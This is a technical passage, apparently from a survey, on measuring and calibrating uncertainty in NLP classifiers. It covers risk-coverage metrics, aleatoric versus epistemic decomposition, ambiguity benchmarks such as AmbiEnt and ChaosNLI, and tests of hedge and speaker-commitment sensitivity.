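**Distance from human labels.** To compare a classifier's output with the human label distribution, Baan, Aziz and colleagues use the total variation distance:

distance = ½ Σ_k |p_k − h_k|

Here h_k is the share of people who chose label k. If people split 0.6 to 0.4 and the classifier outputs 0.9 and 0.1, the distance is 0.3. Comparing only the entropies would be less strict, because an output of 0.4 and 0.6 would match the human entropy while putting the labels in the wrong order.

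On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, RoBERTa's average distance from the distribution of human votes was 0.26, and temperature scaling reduced it to 0.22. The correction left fewer items with very large distances, but also fewer with a nearly perfect match. To find out what a good result would look like, Baan, Aziz and colleagues simulated two nearly ideal classifiers, each time drawing 20 of the 100 human votes for each item and using the resulting shares as the classifier's output. The two simulated classifiers' spreads of distances diverged by only 0.004. RoBERTa's spread diverged from theirs by 0.69, or 0.61 after temperature scaling.

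**Area under the ROC curve (AUROC).** This measures how well a score separates problem inputs from normal ones. (ROC stands for receiver operating characteristic.) If s is a score that should be higher for problem inputs, such as entropy, then

AUROC = P(s_problem > s_normal) + ½ P(s_problem = s_normal)

for one randomly chosen input of each kind. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every problem input has a higher score than every normal one. Because the area depends only on the ranking, a classifier could give every normal input a confidence of 0.999 and every problem input 0.99 and still have an AUROC of 1. It would be a good detector with a suitable threshold, but its confidence on the problem inputs would still be far too high. Reporting mean confidence alongside AUROC shows both facts.

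AUROC also penalises correct confidence if the problem inputs include ambiguous sentences whose readings share a label.

### Risk and coverage when the classifier can abstain

In selective prediction, the classifier answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold reduces coverage and, if confidence is informative, reduces risk. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold.

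The area under this curve (AURC) summarises it, and lower values are better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that the AURC is the average selective risk over evenly spaced levels of coverage. Suppose five predictions, ordered from highest to lowest confidence, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The selective risk is 0 after one or two answers, then 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, so the AURC is 0.197. If the two errors had come last, it would have been 0.13. A random order gives an expected risk equal to the overall error rate at every level of coverage, here 0.4, and *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses this as its baseline.

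Errors at the top of the ranking have a very large effect on AURC. In the five-item example, moving an error from fourth place to third raises the area by 0.07, while moving one from second place to first raises it by 0.20. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticises this weighting and proposes dividing the accepted errors by all inputs instead of by the accepted ones. Each of those moves then adds the same amount, 0.04. The new area has a simple formula, where a is accuracy and AUROC measures how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones:

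area = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

Apart from ties, the product before the plus sign equals the proportion of prediction pairs in which a wrong answer has higher confidence than a right one. Xiao and colleagues used this measure, the reversed pair proportion, to compare encoders. The remaining term depends only on accuracy, so a classifier can improve its area by making fewer errors, even if its confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The same is true of AURC. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, for two classifiers of equal accuracy, one has the better ROC curve throughout if and only if it has the better risk-coverage curve throughout.

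A remedy can improve calibration without improving selective prediction. On SQuAD 2.0 answerability, Hossain and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut BERT's ECE from 18.7 points to 7.9 but left its AURC at 0.3186. The AURC did not change because, with two labels, temperature scaling never changes which of two inputs has the higher confidence, so it cannot change the order in which the classifier abstains. With three labels the order can change slightly, and on MNLI the AURC fell from 0.1446 to 0.1441.

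Temperature scaling changes which predictions pass a fixed confidence threshold. Before scaling, 39% of BERT's MNLI predictions had a confidence of at least 0.9, and 88% of those were right. After scaling, only 18% reached the threshold, and 94% of those were right. A developer who adds temperature scaling to a working system therefore needs to choose the threshold again.

*MedBayes-Lite* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast on medical multiple-choice questions. Combining dropout with calibration in encoders such as BioBERT reduced ECE by 0.23 to 0.33 but did not improve AURC. Ensembles of separately trained models were better at ranking answers by risk.

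Risk-coverage curves can include inputs without a correct label if the tester counts every answer the classifier gives to them as an error. This rewards abstention, but the result depends on how common such inputs are in the test set. Suppose a classifier answers 90% of clear inputs, with 2% of those answers wrong, and also answers 60% of the inputs that have no correct label. If one input in ten has no correct label, the selective risk is about 9%. If half the inputs have no correct label, it is about 41%, although the classifier hasn't changed. The tester therefore can't estimate risk in ordinary use from a test set built to contain many such inputs without reweighting the inputs to match how often each kind occurs in ordinary use.

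### Different causes behind the same confidence

A confidence of 0.5 on a two-label task could come from a sentence that is balanced between the labels or from a model that hasn't learned to classify it. Comparing the predictions from separate dropout passes sometimes distinguishes the two cases. The table gives entropy and mutual information in nats.

| Outputs of the passes | Average output | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of the passes | Mutual information |
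|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5/0.5 | 0.5/0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Half 0.9/0.1, half 0.1/0.9 | 0.5/0.5 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Half 1/0, half 0/1 | 0.5/0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| All 0.99/0.01, with the first label wrong | 0.99/0.01 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

After averaging, the top three rows have the same confidence, margin and entropy, and differ only in mutual information. When every pass gives 0.5/0.5, all versions of the network assign the labels equal probability, but when the passes alternate between 1/0 and 0/1, each version assigns all the probability to one label and the versions differ on which one.

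In the bottom row, every score indicates certainty, but the answer is wrong. Dropout can't help with such an input because it measures how much the passes agree, and they all make the same mistake.

Large language models provide an example of this, though with different scores. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) rewrote the supporting passages for 3,000 questions to contain plausible false information. They then looked at questions that three models had mostly answered correctly without a passage and mostly got wrong with the false one. The estimated epistemic uncertainty stayed low despite the errors. They computed it from the logits of a single pass, so the result does not directly test dropout in an encoder.

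### The dispute over separating two kinds of uncertainty

Rearranging the formula for mutual information gives a sum:

H(p̄) = average entropy of the passes + mutual information

Researchers commonly treat the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this split as standard for selective prediction, detecting unfamiliar inputs and choosing which examples to label next. The equation is not in dispute, but critics doubt that its two terms measure these two kinds of uncertainty.

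Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. Their example is a two-label classifier that knows nothing, so it treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible for the first label. All of its uncertainty should be epistemic, but its mutual information is only 0.19 nats and its average entropy is 0.50. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 0.69 when 0 and 1 are the only candidates and are equally plausible. A classifier with only those candidates knows more than the first one, because it has already learned that the input is not ambiguous.

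They also object to calculating total uncertainty as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. At the start of training, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If those maximums are equal, aleatoric uncertainty must be zero, even when the input is ambiguous. In their experiments with groups of ten image classifiers, the aleatoric estimate on one dataset fell as they added training data. More data should not reduce aleatoric uncertainty, so part of that estimate reflected a lack of training.

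One proposed alternative replaces entropy with variance. For each label, the total is p̄_k(1 − p̄_k), which equals the average of p_k(1 − p_k) over the passes plus the variance of p_k between them. According to *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), this avoids the faults that Wimmer and colleagues found. It fixes one of them, since moving all the probabilities up or down by the same amount leaves their variance unchanged. But variance is still larger for conflict than for ignorance. It is 0.25 when half the passes give 0 and half give 1, and 0.083 when every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible.

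Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that the two terms can't vary independently when the average entropy is low. With N passes, the constraint applies up to an average entropy of ln(2)/N, or about 0.07 nats for ten passes, so it covers a wider range with fewer passes. They prove the exact boundary for two labels and leave the general case as a conjecture.

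Suppose ten passes have an average output of 0.99/0.01. Their mutual information is at most 0.023 nats, reached when nine passes give exactly 1/0 and the tenth gives 0.9/0.1, and this is still less than their average entropy of 0.033 nats. This limit is part of the reason a confident classifier appears to have little epistemic uncertainty. With 100 passes and the same average, 99 could give 1/0 and one 0/1, which would make the entire 0.056 nats epistemic. In tests on image classifiers, Christensen and colleagues found that the epistemic share rose with the number of models or passes and fell to about 20% in the largest networks.

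Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty often rise and fall together. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language model agents, cites a benchmark that found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the two across a wide range of methods. Both kinds of estimate were about equally good at detecting unfamiliar inputs and at predicting disagreement between annotators. The paper concludes that they capture the same uncertainty in practice.

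A high correlation does not prove that the estimates are faulty, because ambiguous inputs may also be the hardest for a classifier to learn. Two accurate estimates would then rise together. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a theorem to this effect. A fairer test uses inputs that should have high uncertainty of one kind and low uncertainty of the other, such as clear sentences in an unfamiliar dialect and ambiguous sentences in familiar language.

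Training the two estimates separately can also reduce the correlation. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one set of parameters to predict label ambiguity and another to predict the model's errors. Across five benchmarks, the correlation fell substantially, and the aleatoric estimates followed the ambiguity recorded in the annotations. This method needs ambiguity data for training, which most classification datasets lack.

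A further argument concerns what any score could achieve without such data. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, define epistemic uncertainty as the divergence between the true distribution of answers, p*, and the predicted one:

KL(p* ‖ p) = Σ_k p*_k ln(p*_k / p_k)

If each question has one correct answer, this divergence equals −ln of the probability that the model gives to that answer. An output with high entropy can't give any answer a high probability, so it must have high epistemic uncertainty. This doesn't hold for ambiguous questions. If people split 60 to 40 between two labels, an output of 0.6/0.4 has a divergence of zero. If everyone would choose the second label, the same output has a divergence of 0.92. Neither entropy nor any other measure calculated from the output alone can distinguish these cases.

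Tomov and colleagues extend the argument to groups of models. If half the models output 1/0 and half output 0/1, mutual information is maximal. But if people are equally divided between the two labels, the average output is exactly right, and the epistemic uncertainty, as they define it, is zero.

This last step depends on their definition of epistemic uncertainty. Someone who takes it to mean doubt about which model is correct could reply that the disagreement between the passes does reflect such doubt, and that their average is right by luck. For a user who acts only on the average output, only its distance from the true distribution matters, but the disagreement may still help a developer decide whether to collect more data. The proof about single outputs applies to any classifier, including an encoder, but Tomov and colleagues ran their experiments on large language models, where existing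 methods came close to chance on ambiguous questions.

In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual aleatoric term combines two things. Specification uncertainty would disappear if someone clarified the input, and residual aleatoric uncertainty would remain. For an ambiguous sentence, specification uncertainty is the entropy of the average label probabilities across readings, minus the average entropy of the individual readings. If 70% of readers take "The film was unbelievable" as praise and 30% as complaint, and each reading settles the label, all 0.61 nats of entropy are specification uncertainty. "The bank closed" has no specification uncertainty if both of its readings are neutral.

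They tested the idea on large language models by generating possible clarifications of each question. One test set contained 1,000 questions, each in a normal and a damaged version, and the other contained 1,141 ambiguous and 830 unambiguous questions. With the smaller of their two Gemma models, ordinary total entropy detected damaged questions with an AUROC of 0.73 but ambiguous ones with only 0.50, which is no better than chance. Specification uncertainty reached 0.78 on damaged questions and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. To use the method with an encoder classifier, a developer would need rewritten versions of each input that cover its plausible readings, and an estimate of how likely each reading is.

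## Testing ambiguous words and sentences

The simplest large test of ambiguity uses single words. A classifier should be confident when the context shows which sense of a word the writer meant, and less confident when a tester removes that context. Sentences are harder to test because people must find the possible readings and decide which label each one supports.

### Ambiguous words

Word-sense disambiguation is the task of choosing which dictionary sense a word has in a given text. In *Ambiguity Meets Uncertainty*, Liu and Liu (2023) tested a BERT-large classifier that chooses among the senses listed in WordNet, a large electronic dictionary. The classifier was trained on SemCor, a body of English text with hand-labelled senses. They ran it on five standard test sets, both in the ordinary way and with 20 passes of Monte Carlo dropout.

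Averaging the passes barely improved the ranking of right and wrong answers. The share of prediction pairs in the wrong order was 9.8% for ordinary confidence and 9.4% for the confidence of the averaged output. Mutual information did worse, at 11.5%. Averaging had a larger effect on the uncertainty scores of wrong answers. In a single pass, these scores clustered near zero, so the classifier made many of its errors with high confidence. After averaging, they spread more evenly. Liu and Liu therefore measured uncertainty in their main tests as one minus the averaged confidence.

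They separated uncertainty due to ambiguous data from uncertainty due to what the model had not learned by changing the test inputs rather than the score. To create ambiguity, they cut the text down to a few words on each side of the target word. In "The spring had dried up by August", for example, keeping one word on each side of "spring" leaves "The spring had", which could refer to a season, a coil or a source of water. Keeping three words on each side includes "dried up", which makes the sense clear. In a second version, they instead kept the words closest to the target in the sentence's grammatical structure.

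The test for ignorance used 42D, a dataset of full sentences from the British National Corpus. The correct sense of each target word never occurs in SemCor and is never the first sense in WordNet. A reader can tell what the word means, but the classifier has had no training example of that meaning.

In both versions of the first test, the classifier became more accurate and less uncertain as Liu and Liu restored more context. On 42D, it was about as inaccurate as on target words with no context, but it was clearly more confident, especially when it was wrong. Mutual information, which is meant to detect this kind of gap in a model's knowledge, showed the same pattern. The dropout passes all come from one trained network, so they probably shared its bias toward familiar senses.

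Liu and Liu conclude that the classifier captures data uncertainty adequately but underestimates model uncertainty. The second claim is better supported. Nobody judged how ambiguous the shortened texts were, so the first test shows that confidence falls, as it should, but not that it falls far enough. A fragment such as "The spring had" is also unlike the sentences in SemCor, so unfamiliar input may explain part of the fall.

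Annotators also gave more than one correct sense to 340 of the test words shown in full context. The classifier's average confidence was 0.78 on these words and 0.88 on the other 6,913. Some of this difference may come from the number of dictionary senses the classifier could choose from. Words with more senses may be more likely to receive several labels, and having more senses to choose from also allows lower confidence. Among words with a single correct sense, average confidence fell from 0.96 for those with one or two dictionary senses to 0.78 for those with more than six.

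### How AmbiEnt defines an ambiguous sentence

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 NLI items that can each have more than one correct label. A sentence counts as ambiguous only if its readings lead to different labels, so a classifier isn't penalised for justified confidence. About 35% of the items are ambiguous by this definition.

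For example, AmbiEnt pairs the premise "John and Anna are married" with the hypothesis "John and Anna are not a couple". If the premise means they are married to each other, the hypothesis contradicts it. If it means each is married, but not necessarily to each other, the hypothesis is neutral. AmbiEnt stores both labels, with a rewritten premise for each reading.

The researchers wrote 142 of the items themselves or took them from textbooks and existing datasets. For the rest, they started from WANLI, an NLI dataset with two annotators per item. They picked items on which the annotators had disagreed, grouped each with four similar ones, and asked InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model, to write more pairs of the same kind. This gave about 104,000 pairs. They removed obvious failures and kept only pairs for which a RoBERTa-large classifier gave at least two labels a probability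 of 0.05 or more. They then balanced the label combinations, which left 16,826 pairs.

Linguistics students annotated 2,616 of these, with two students working on each pair. Each student chose every label that a plausible reading supported and wrote a clarified version of the pair for each label. The researchers merged the two sets of answers, added readings that both students had missed, and discarded pairs that were merely vague, such as those that depended on whether a six-foot man is "tall". This left 1,503 pairs. In a sample of 100 ambiguous items, about 45% were ambiguous because the literal and implied meanings differed, and only 20% because a word had several senses.

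Encoders may look less overconfident on AmbiEnt than they would on ambiguous sentences collected without a model's help. If RoBERTa was nearly certain of one label for an ambiguous sentence, the RoBERTa filter removed that sentence before any person saw it, so the dataset is missing the failures that are most important for testing overconfidence.

To check the annotations, nine crowdworkers reviewed each ambiguous item. They first chose one label for the original pair, and their agreement was close to chance, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.12 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They then judged possible readings of the ambiguous sentence and labelled the pair again with each reading substituted. Kappa rose to 0.67. The workers accepted 96.7% of the true readings, but also 46.7% of the distractors, which the researchers had made by machine-translating the sentence into Yoruba and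 back. Some distractors were faithful paraphrases, so the workers who accepted them weren't necessarily careless.

### How encoders did on AmbiEnt

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned several RoBERTa-large models on existing NLI data and tested whether they predicted the exact set of correct labels. The best model treated each of the seven possible label sets as a separate class and got 43.6% right, compared with 14.3% for random guessing. Its score fell to 37.8% when it also had to label every clarified version of the input correctly. Two models trained to predict the distribution of human labels got 21.0% and 24.3%.

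Liu and colleagues compare the encoder's 43.6% with 89.7% for crowdworkers, but the workers had an easier task. They saw the possible readings and only had to recognise them, while the encoder had to work from the original sentences. A more useful comparison is with a perfect NLI classifier that never reported ambiguity, which would score about 65% because about that share of AmbiEnt items have a single correct label. The best encoder scored well below that, so it must have made many errors on unambiguous items too. The ranking of the encoders is also hard to interpret, because the two best had trained on WANLI, the source of most AmbiEnt items.

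One of these two had a separate yes-or-no output for each label. The researchers chose the threshold for "yes" that worked best on development items, which corresponds to a probability of only about 0.12. A user who counted only labels with probabilities above 0.5 would therefore have missed many valid second labels.

Liu and colleagues also used this encoder to look for ambiguity in 200 political claims. They generated five paraphrases of each claim and flagged the claim if the encoder gave more than one label to any claim-paraphrase pair. This caught 88.8% of the claims that fact-checkers had described as ambiguous, but only 12.4% of the flagged claims were among these. Some of the others were ambiguous in ways the fact-checkers had not mentioned, so 12.4% understates the method's precision.

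### How far encoder outputs are from human labels

AmbiEnt records which labels are defensible but not how many people would choose each. ChaosNLI has 100 human labels per item, so its label distributions can be compared directly with an encoder's probabilities. Nie and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and other models on more than 900,000 SNLI and MNLI pairs and compared their outputs with these human distributions.

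The table gives two measures, and lower is better for both. The Jensen-Shannon distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The KL divergence of the encoder's probabilities from the human label shares has no upper limit. The bottom row compares the original annotators with a new group on 200 sampled items from each part of the dataset.

| Output | SNLI distance | SNLI divergence | MNLI distance | MNLI divergence |
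|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third for each label | 0.383 | 0.546 | 0.302 | 0.356 |
| DistilBERT | 0.244 | 0.468 | 0.313 | 0.665 |
| BERT-base | 0.235 | 0.481 | 0.306 | 0.720 |
| BERT-large | 0.230 | 0.502 | 0.315 | 0.845 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.221 | 0.494 | 0.311 | 0.870 |
| New group of annotators | 0.061 | 0.041 | 0.070 | 0.038 |

On the MNLI items, a fixed output of one third for each label was closer to the human distribution than any encoder's output. KL divergence makes the difference especially large because it heavily penalises a classifier for giving almost no probability to a label many people choose. Suppose people split 0.6, 0.4 and 0 across the three labels. An output of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a divergence of 1.18, compared with 0.43 for an even spread, even though the confident output ranks the majority label first.

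More accurate encoders were not closer to the distributions of human labels. RoBERTa-large matched the majority label on 64% of the MNLI items and DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, matched it on 51%, but DistilBERT's predictions diverged less from the human distributions. On MNLI, the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa were further from the human distributions than the base versions by both measures. Switching to a larger encoder may therefore improve the labels but make the predicted probabilities a worse estimate of how readers disagree.

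Nie and colleagues also grouped the SNLI and MNLI items by how much the annotators disagreed. The encoders' accuracy fell from about 90% on the items with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least. The encoders would be calibrated across these groups only if their average confidence also fell by about 40 percentage points.

### Training on many labels for each item

The average level of confidence is fairly easy to correct. When Tao and colleagues tested RoBERTa and DeBERTa on ChaosNLI, ordinary temperature scaling left calibration errors of more than 10 points. A variant called LS-TS reduced these to 4.2 and 2.7 points using only the majority labels. But a single temperature softens every output, so it can't help a classifier identify ambiguous sentences.

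Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, compared training on majority labels with training on full distributions of human labels. The experiment used the 3,113 SNLI and MNLI items in ChaosNLI, with 2,179 for training and 467 for the final test. The main model was a base-size DeBERTa already trained for NLI on ordinary labels. One version was trained on each item's majority label, so its target was 1 for that label and 0 for the others. Another was trained on the full human distribution, such as 0.62, 0.25 and 0.13.

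Kohli also tried label smoothing, which needs no extra annotation. At a strength of 0.3, it sets the majority label's target to 0.8 on every item, whether or not people agreed on that label. The table includes the correlation between the entropy of the model's output and that of the human labels, which is high if the model is most uncertain where people disagree most. The two right-hand columns give the KL divergence for the third of the items with the least disagreement and the third with the most.

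| Training target | Accuracy | KL divergence | Entropy correlation | Least disputed third | Most disputed third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 76.9% | 0.226 | 0.487 | 0.158 | 0.299 |
| Label smoothing, 0.3 | 77.4% | 0.177 | 0.460 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Label smoothing, 0.5 | 77.5% | 0.201 | 0.446 | 0.265 | 0.143 |
| Human distribution | 77.8% | 0.136 | 0.643 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

An encoder trained on majority labels is already somewhat less certain on disputed items, as the correlation of 0.487 in the top row shows. Temperature scaling barely changed the correlation, to 0.491. Label smoothing moved the outputs closer to the human distributions on average but did not improve the correlation at any of the five strengths Kohli tried. Strong smoothing helped on the most disputed items only by making the classifier too uncertain about clear ones. Training on the human distributions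 raised the correlation to 0.643 with no loss of accuracy.

Nie and colleagues found a divergence of about 0.04 between two groups of annotators. If we take that as the best achievable result, the fall from 0.226 to 0.136 closed about 48% of the gap, although the two studies used different samples of items. A correlation of 0.643 also leaves more than half of the variance in human disagreement unexplained.

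The best model was trained and tested on labels from the same annotators, so it might have learned their habits. Kohli repeated the experiment with 80 annotators for training and the other 20 for testing. The correlation was 0.577 for the model trained on distributions and 0.425 for the one trained on majority labels, so most of the advantage remained. The advantage was larger with RoBERTa-large, where training on human distributions gave a correlation of 0.615 and label smoothing gave at most 0.366.

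*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) reports the same contrast. Its models trained on single labels put nearly all their probability on one answer even when annotators disagreed, while those trained on label distributions reproduced the spread of annotators' answers.

Kohli also varied the number of annotators per item. Three gave 81% of the improvement in KL divergence but only 51% of the improvement in the correlation, while 20 gave 94% and 89%. A few labels are enough to estimate the leading answer's share, but telling a 60–40 split from an 80–20 one takes more. A developer who wants to send ambiguous inputs to a human reviewer therefore needs more labels per item than one who only wants lower average confidence. Kohli kept the items fixed, so the results don't show whether spending the same budget on more items, with fewer labels each, would work better.

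These results come from items on which the original annotators had disagreed, and a training set of ordinary sentences would contain far fewer such items. In a smaller test on 990 conversations, each rated safe or unsafe by at least 58 people, the correlation rose from 0.440 to 0.771. Kohli treats this result as exploratory, but it suggests the method could also help with content moderation.

### Representing ambiguity and reporting it

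An encoder's internal vectors can show whether a sentence is ambiguous even when the model's output probabilities don't, because the output layer uses only a small part of the information in the vectors.

The reason is that the probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits. Let w_i be BERT-base's 768 output weights for label i, and let v be a change to the vector. If

(w_i − w_j) · v = 0 for every pair of labels i and j,

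then the change has no effect on any of the probabilities. With three labels, this condition leaves at least 766 independent directions in which the vector can change freely. If ambiguous and clear sentences differed only along one of them, a second classifier could separate the two groups perfectly while the first gave both a confidence of 0.98.

Researchers call this second classifier a probe. They freeze the encoder, collect its vectors for ambiguous and unambiguous sentences, and train a small network to tell the two groups apart. In *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes*, Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar (2022) did this with BERT and GPT-2, a generative model. They used 461 image captions with ambiguous verbs and 461 captions chosen at random, and tested vectors from every layer.

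The BERT probes consistently scored above the 50% expected from guessing, but a baseline that used only word frequencies did about as well. In one comparison, the probe on a first-layer vector reached 58% and the baseline 66%. Words such as "man" and "woman" were among the baseline's strongest clues that a caption was unambiguous. The probes may have relied on similar differences in vocabulary rather than on a representation of ambiguity.

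Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that the models do not encode ambiguity in an accessible way, but the data show only that these probes found no clear sign of it. The random captions could also have been ambiguous, since nobody had checked them, and the two groups were not matched pairs that differed only in ambiguity. A larger dataset or a different probe might reveal a signal that these probes missed.

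A probe that clearly beat the word baseline would show only that the vectors contain information about ambiguity. To find out whether the output probabilities reflect it, a tester would need to measure how well the output entropy separates the same sentences. If the probe had an AUROC of 0.9 and the entropy only 0.6, most of the available information would not be reaching the probabilities. Conversely, confidence might fall on ambiguous sentences because they are longer or contain rarer words, even if the network had no representation of ambiguity itself.

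Kohli's results are consistent with the model already holding some information about ambiguity that its output doesn't show. Training on about 2,200 items with human distributions made the output follow disagreement much more closely, and a model seems unlikely to learn to recognise ambiguity from scratch with so few examples. But training adjusted the whole network, so it may have created the information instead of exposing it. Kohli also cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who trained only a small network on frozen vectors with the same kind of target and reached a correlation of 0.284, far below Kohli's 0.643. The gap suggests that much of the improvement depends on changing the encoder itself, although the two experiments differed in other ways.

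### Generative models

Generative models have a related problem. Tomov and colleagues tested how well uncertainty scores rank questions by the model's error, using six open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. With Gemma 3 12B, the entropy of the answers ranked pairs of questions correctly 91% of the time when the questions had one answer, but only 55% and 66% of the time on two sets of questions with several valid answers. The result may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026, which are much larger. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) tries to improve confidence estimates by finding a direction in the model's internal vectors associated with ambiguity and adjusting the model along it. The study measures confidence both from the logits and from the number the model gives when asked.

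## Testing sensitivity to hedges such as "probably" and "might"

A hedge expresses the speaker's doubt, so a classifier can interpret it correctly and stay confident. But the hedge should change the classifier's answer to questions about how likely the event is.

Suppose the hypothesis is "It is certain that Anna is at home". A classifier might return entailment at 0.98 for the premise "Anna is definitely at home" and neutral at 0.98 for "Anna is probably at home". Both answers are right, although its confidence hasn't changed. Another classifier might return entailment for both premises, at 0.98 and then 0.85. Its confidence falls, but its second answer is wrong. Results such as those of Hossain and colleagues are therefore hard to interpret. Their probe, which used a single input per hedge, gave a confidence of 0.99 for "possibly" and 0.85 for "might". A hedge test has to check that the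 predicted label, or a graded judgement of how likely the event is, changes in the right order across hedges.

### An item set with an expected label at each step

Hypotheses that state a degree of likelihood work better than the plain hypothesis "Anna is at home", which has two problems. The correct label for a premise with "probably" depends on the definition of entailment. Under the strict definition, the label is neutral for every hedge weaker than "definitely", so the labels can't separate "probably" from "possibly".

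| Premise | "It is certain that Anna is at home" | "It is more likely than not that Anna is at home" | "There is at least some chance that Anna is at home" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anna is definitely at home" | Entailment | Entailment | Entailment |
| "Anna is probably at home" | Neutral | Entailment | Entailment |
| "Anna is possibly at home" | Neutral | Neutral | Entailment |
| "Anna might be at home" | Neutral | Neutral | Entailment |

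These labels follow inference rules that Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) used to test generative models in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. Whatever must be true is also probable, and whatever is probable is also possible, but neither inference works in reverse. Under these rules, "might" and "possibly" are equally weak, so a tester who expected a further drop between the bottom two rows would penalise a correct classifier.

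None of the hypotheses repeats the hedge in its premise, so a classifier can't succeed by matching words. Without "at least", some readers would reject the step from "definitely" to "some chance", because people rarely say there is a chance of something they know is true. Some readers may also feel that "probably" contradicts "It is certain", since a speaker who was certain would not have hedged. A tester can allow for this by counting neutral and contradiction together as "not entailed".

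Accuracy is a poor summary of the results. A classifier that ignored the hedges would give the same label throughout each column and could still get nine of the 12 labels right, or 75%. The label should change in two places, between "definitely" and "probably" in the "certain" column and between "probably" and "possibly" in the "more likely than not" column. Checking these changes is more informative because a classifier that ignored hedges would miss both. The probability of entailment should also drop sharply at these two points and stay roughly level elsewhere. Recording it would reveal a classifier whose probabilities shift in the right direction but not enough to change its label.

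Hasan and colleagues found that overall accuracy can be misleading. One small model, Qwen3 0.6B, got 54.8% of the questions right by nearly always answering yes. On questions without negation, it accepted 99.7% of the valid inferences but rejected only 3% of the invalid ones. Hasan and colleagues therefore scored each model by the lower of two accuracies, one on questions whose correct answer was yes and the other on questions whose correct answer was no. Only nine of the 29 models scored above the 50% expected from guessing. Leaving out the negated questions raised that number only to ten, so negation does not explain why most models failed. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, correctly judged about 98% of both the valid and the invalid inferences in questions without negation.

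The full set would repeat the 12 pairs with many names and situations. It should include a non-hedging adverb as a control, as in "Anna is currently at home". If "currently" shifts the probabilities as much as "probably" does, the classifier is reacting to an extra word and not to the meaning of the hedge. "May" and "must" are best left out, because "Anna may stay at home" can express permission and "Anna must stay at home" can express an order.

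### Models of speaker commitment

The largest source of evidence on graded judgements is the CommitmentBank, a collection of 1,200 short passages from news, fiction and conversation. In each passage, a verb such as "think" or "know" introduces a clause, and the verb appears in a question, a conditional, a negation or a phrase with a modal such as "might". For each passage, at least eight people rated how certain the speaker was that the clause was true, from −3 (certain it is false) to 3 (certain it is true).

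Jiang and de Marneffe (2019), in *Do you know that Florence is packed with visitors?*, tested two systems that did not use BERT, one rule-based and one a recurrent neural network. On the 556 passages with the highest agreement, the systems' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.50 and 0.33. They then sorted the ratings into three groups. On the 37 passages where the speaker was not certain either way, the systems' F1 scores were 0 and 0.11. They conclude that the systems could identify the direction of a speaker's commitment but not its degree.

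A companion paper, *Evaluating BERT for natural language inference* (2019), turned the same 556 passages into NLI items, with the dependent clause as the hypothesis. BERT-large fine-tuned on MNLI got 77.6% of the 250 test items right. Five simple rules did better, at 81.2%. One was to predict contradiction whenever the speaker says "I don't think", "I don't know" or "I don't believe". Further fine-tuning on 250 CommitmentBank items raised BERT's accuracy to 91.2%, compared with 98.9% for people.

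This improvement shows little about degrees of certainty. Only 16 of the test items were neutral, and every version of BERT did poorly on them. The selection had also removed passages whose ratings were spread out, which are the most likely to express partial commitment.

In the training items, "might", "could" and "perhaps" were among the strongest clues for entailment, because 63 of the 115 entailment items involved a modal. In a sentence like "You might have noticed that the shop is closed", the hedge applies to the noticing, and the speaker still presents the closure as a fact. A classifier that treated every "might" as doubt would mislabel this example. A good item set should include some premises in which the hedge is outside the clause being tested and the correct label is entailment.

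In *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2021) trained BERT-large to predict human ratings on a scale from −3 to 3 instead of three-way labels. When the training data included CommitmentBank passages, the predictions had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the human ratings, depending on the training method. When the model was trained only on four other datasets, with about 39,000 annotated events, the correlation was 0.59 and the average error was 1.40 points. RoBERTa performed only slightly better than BERT.

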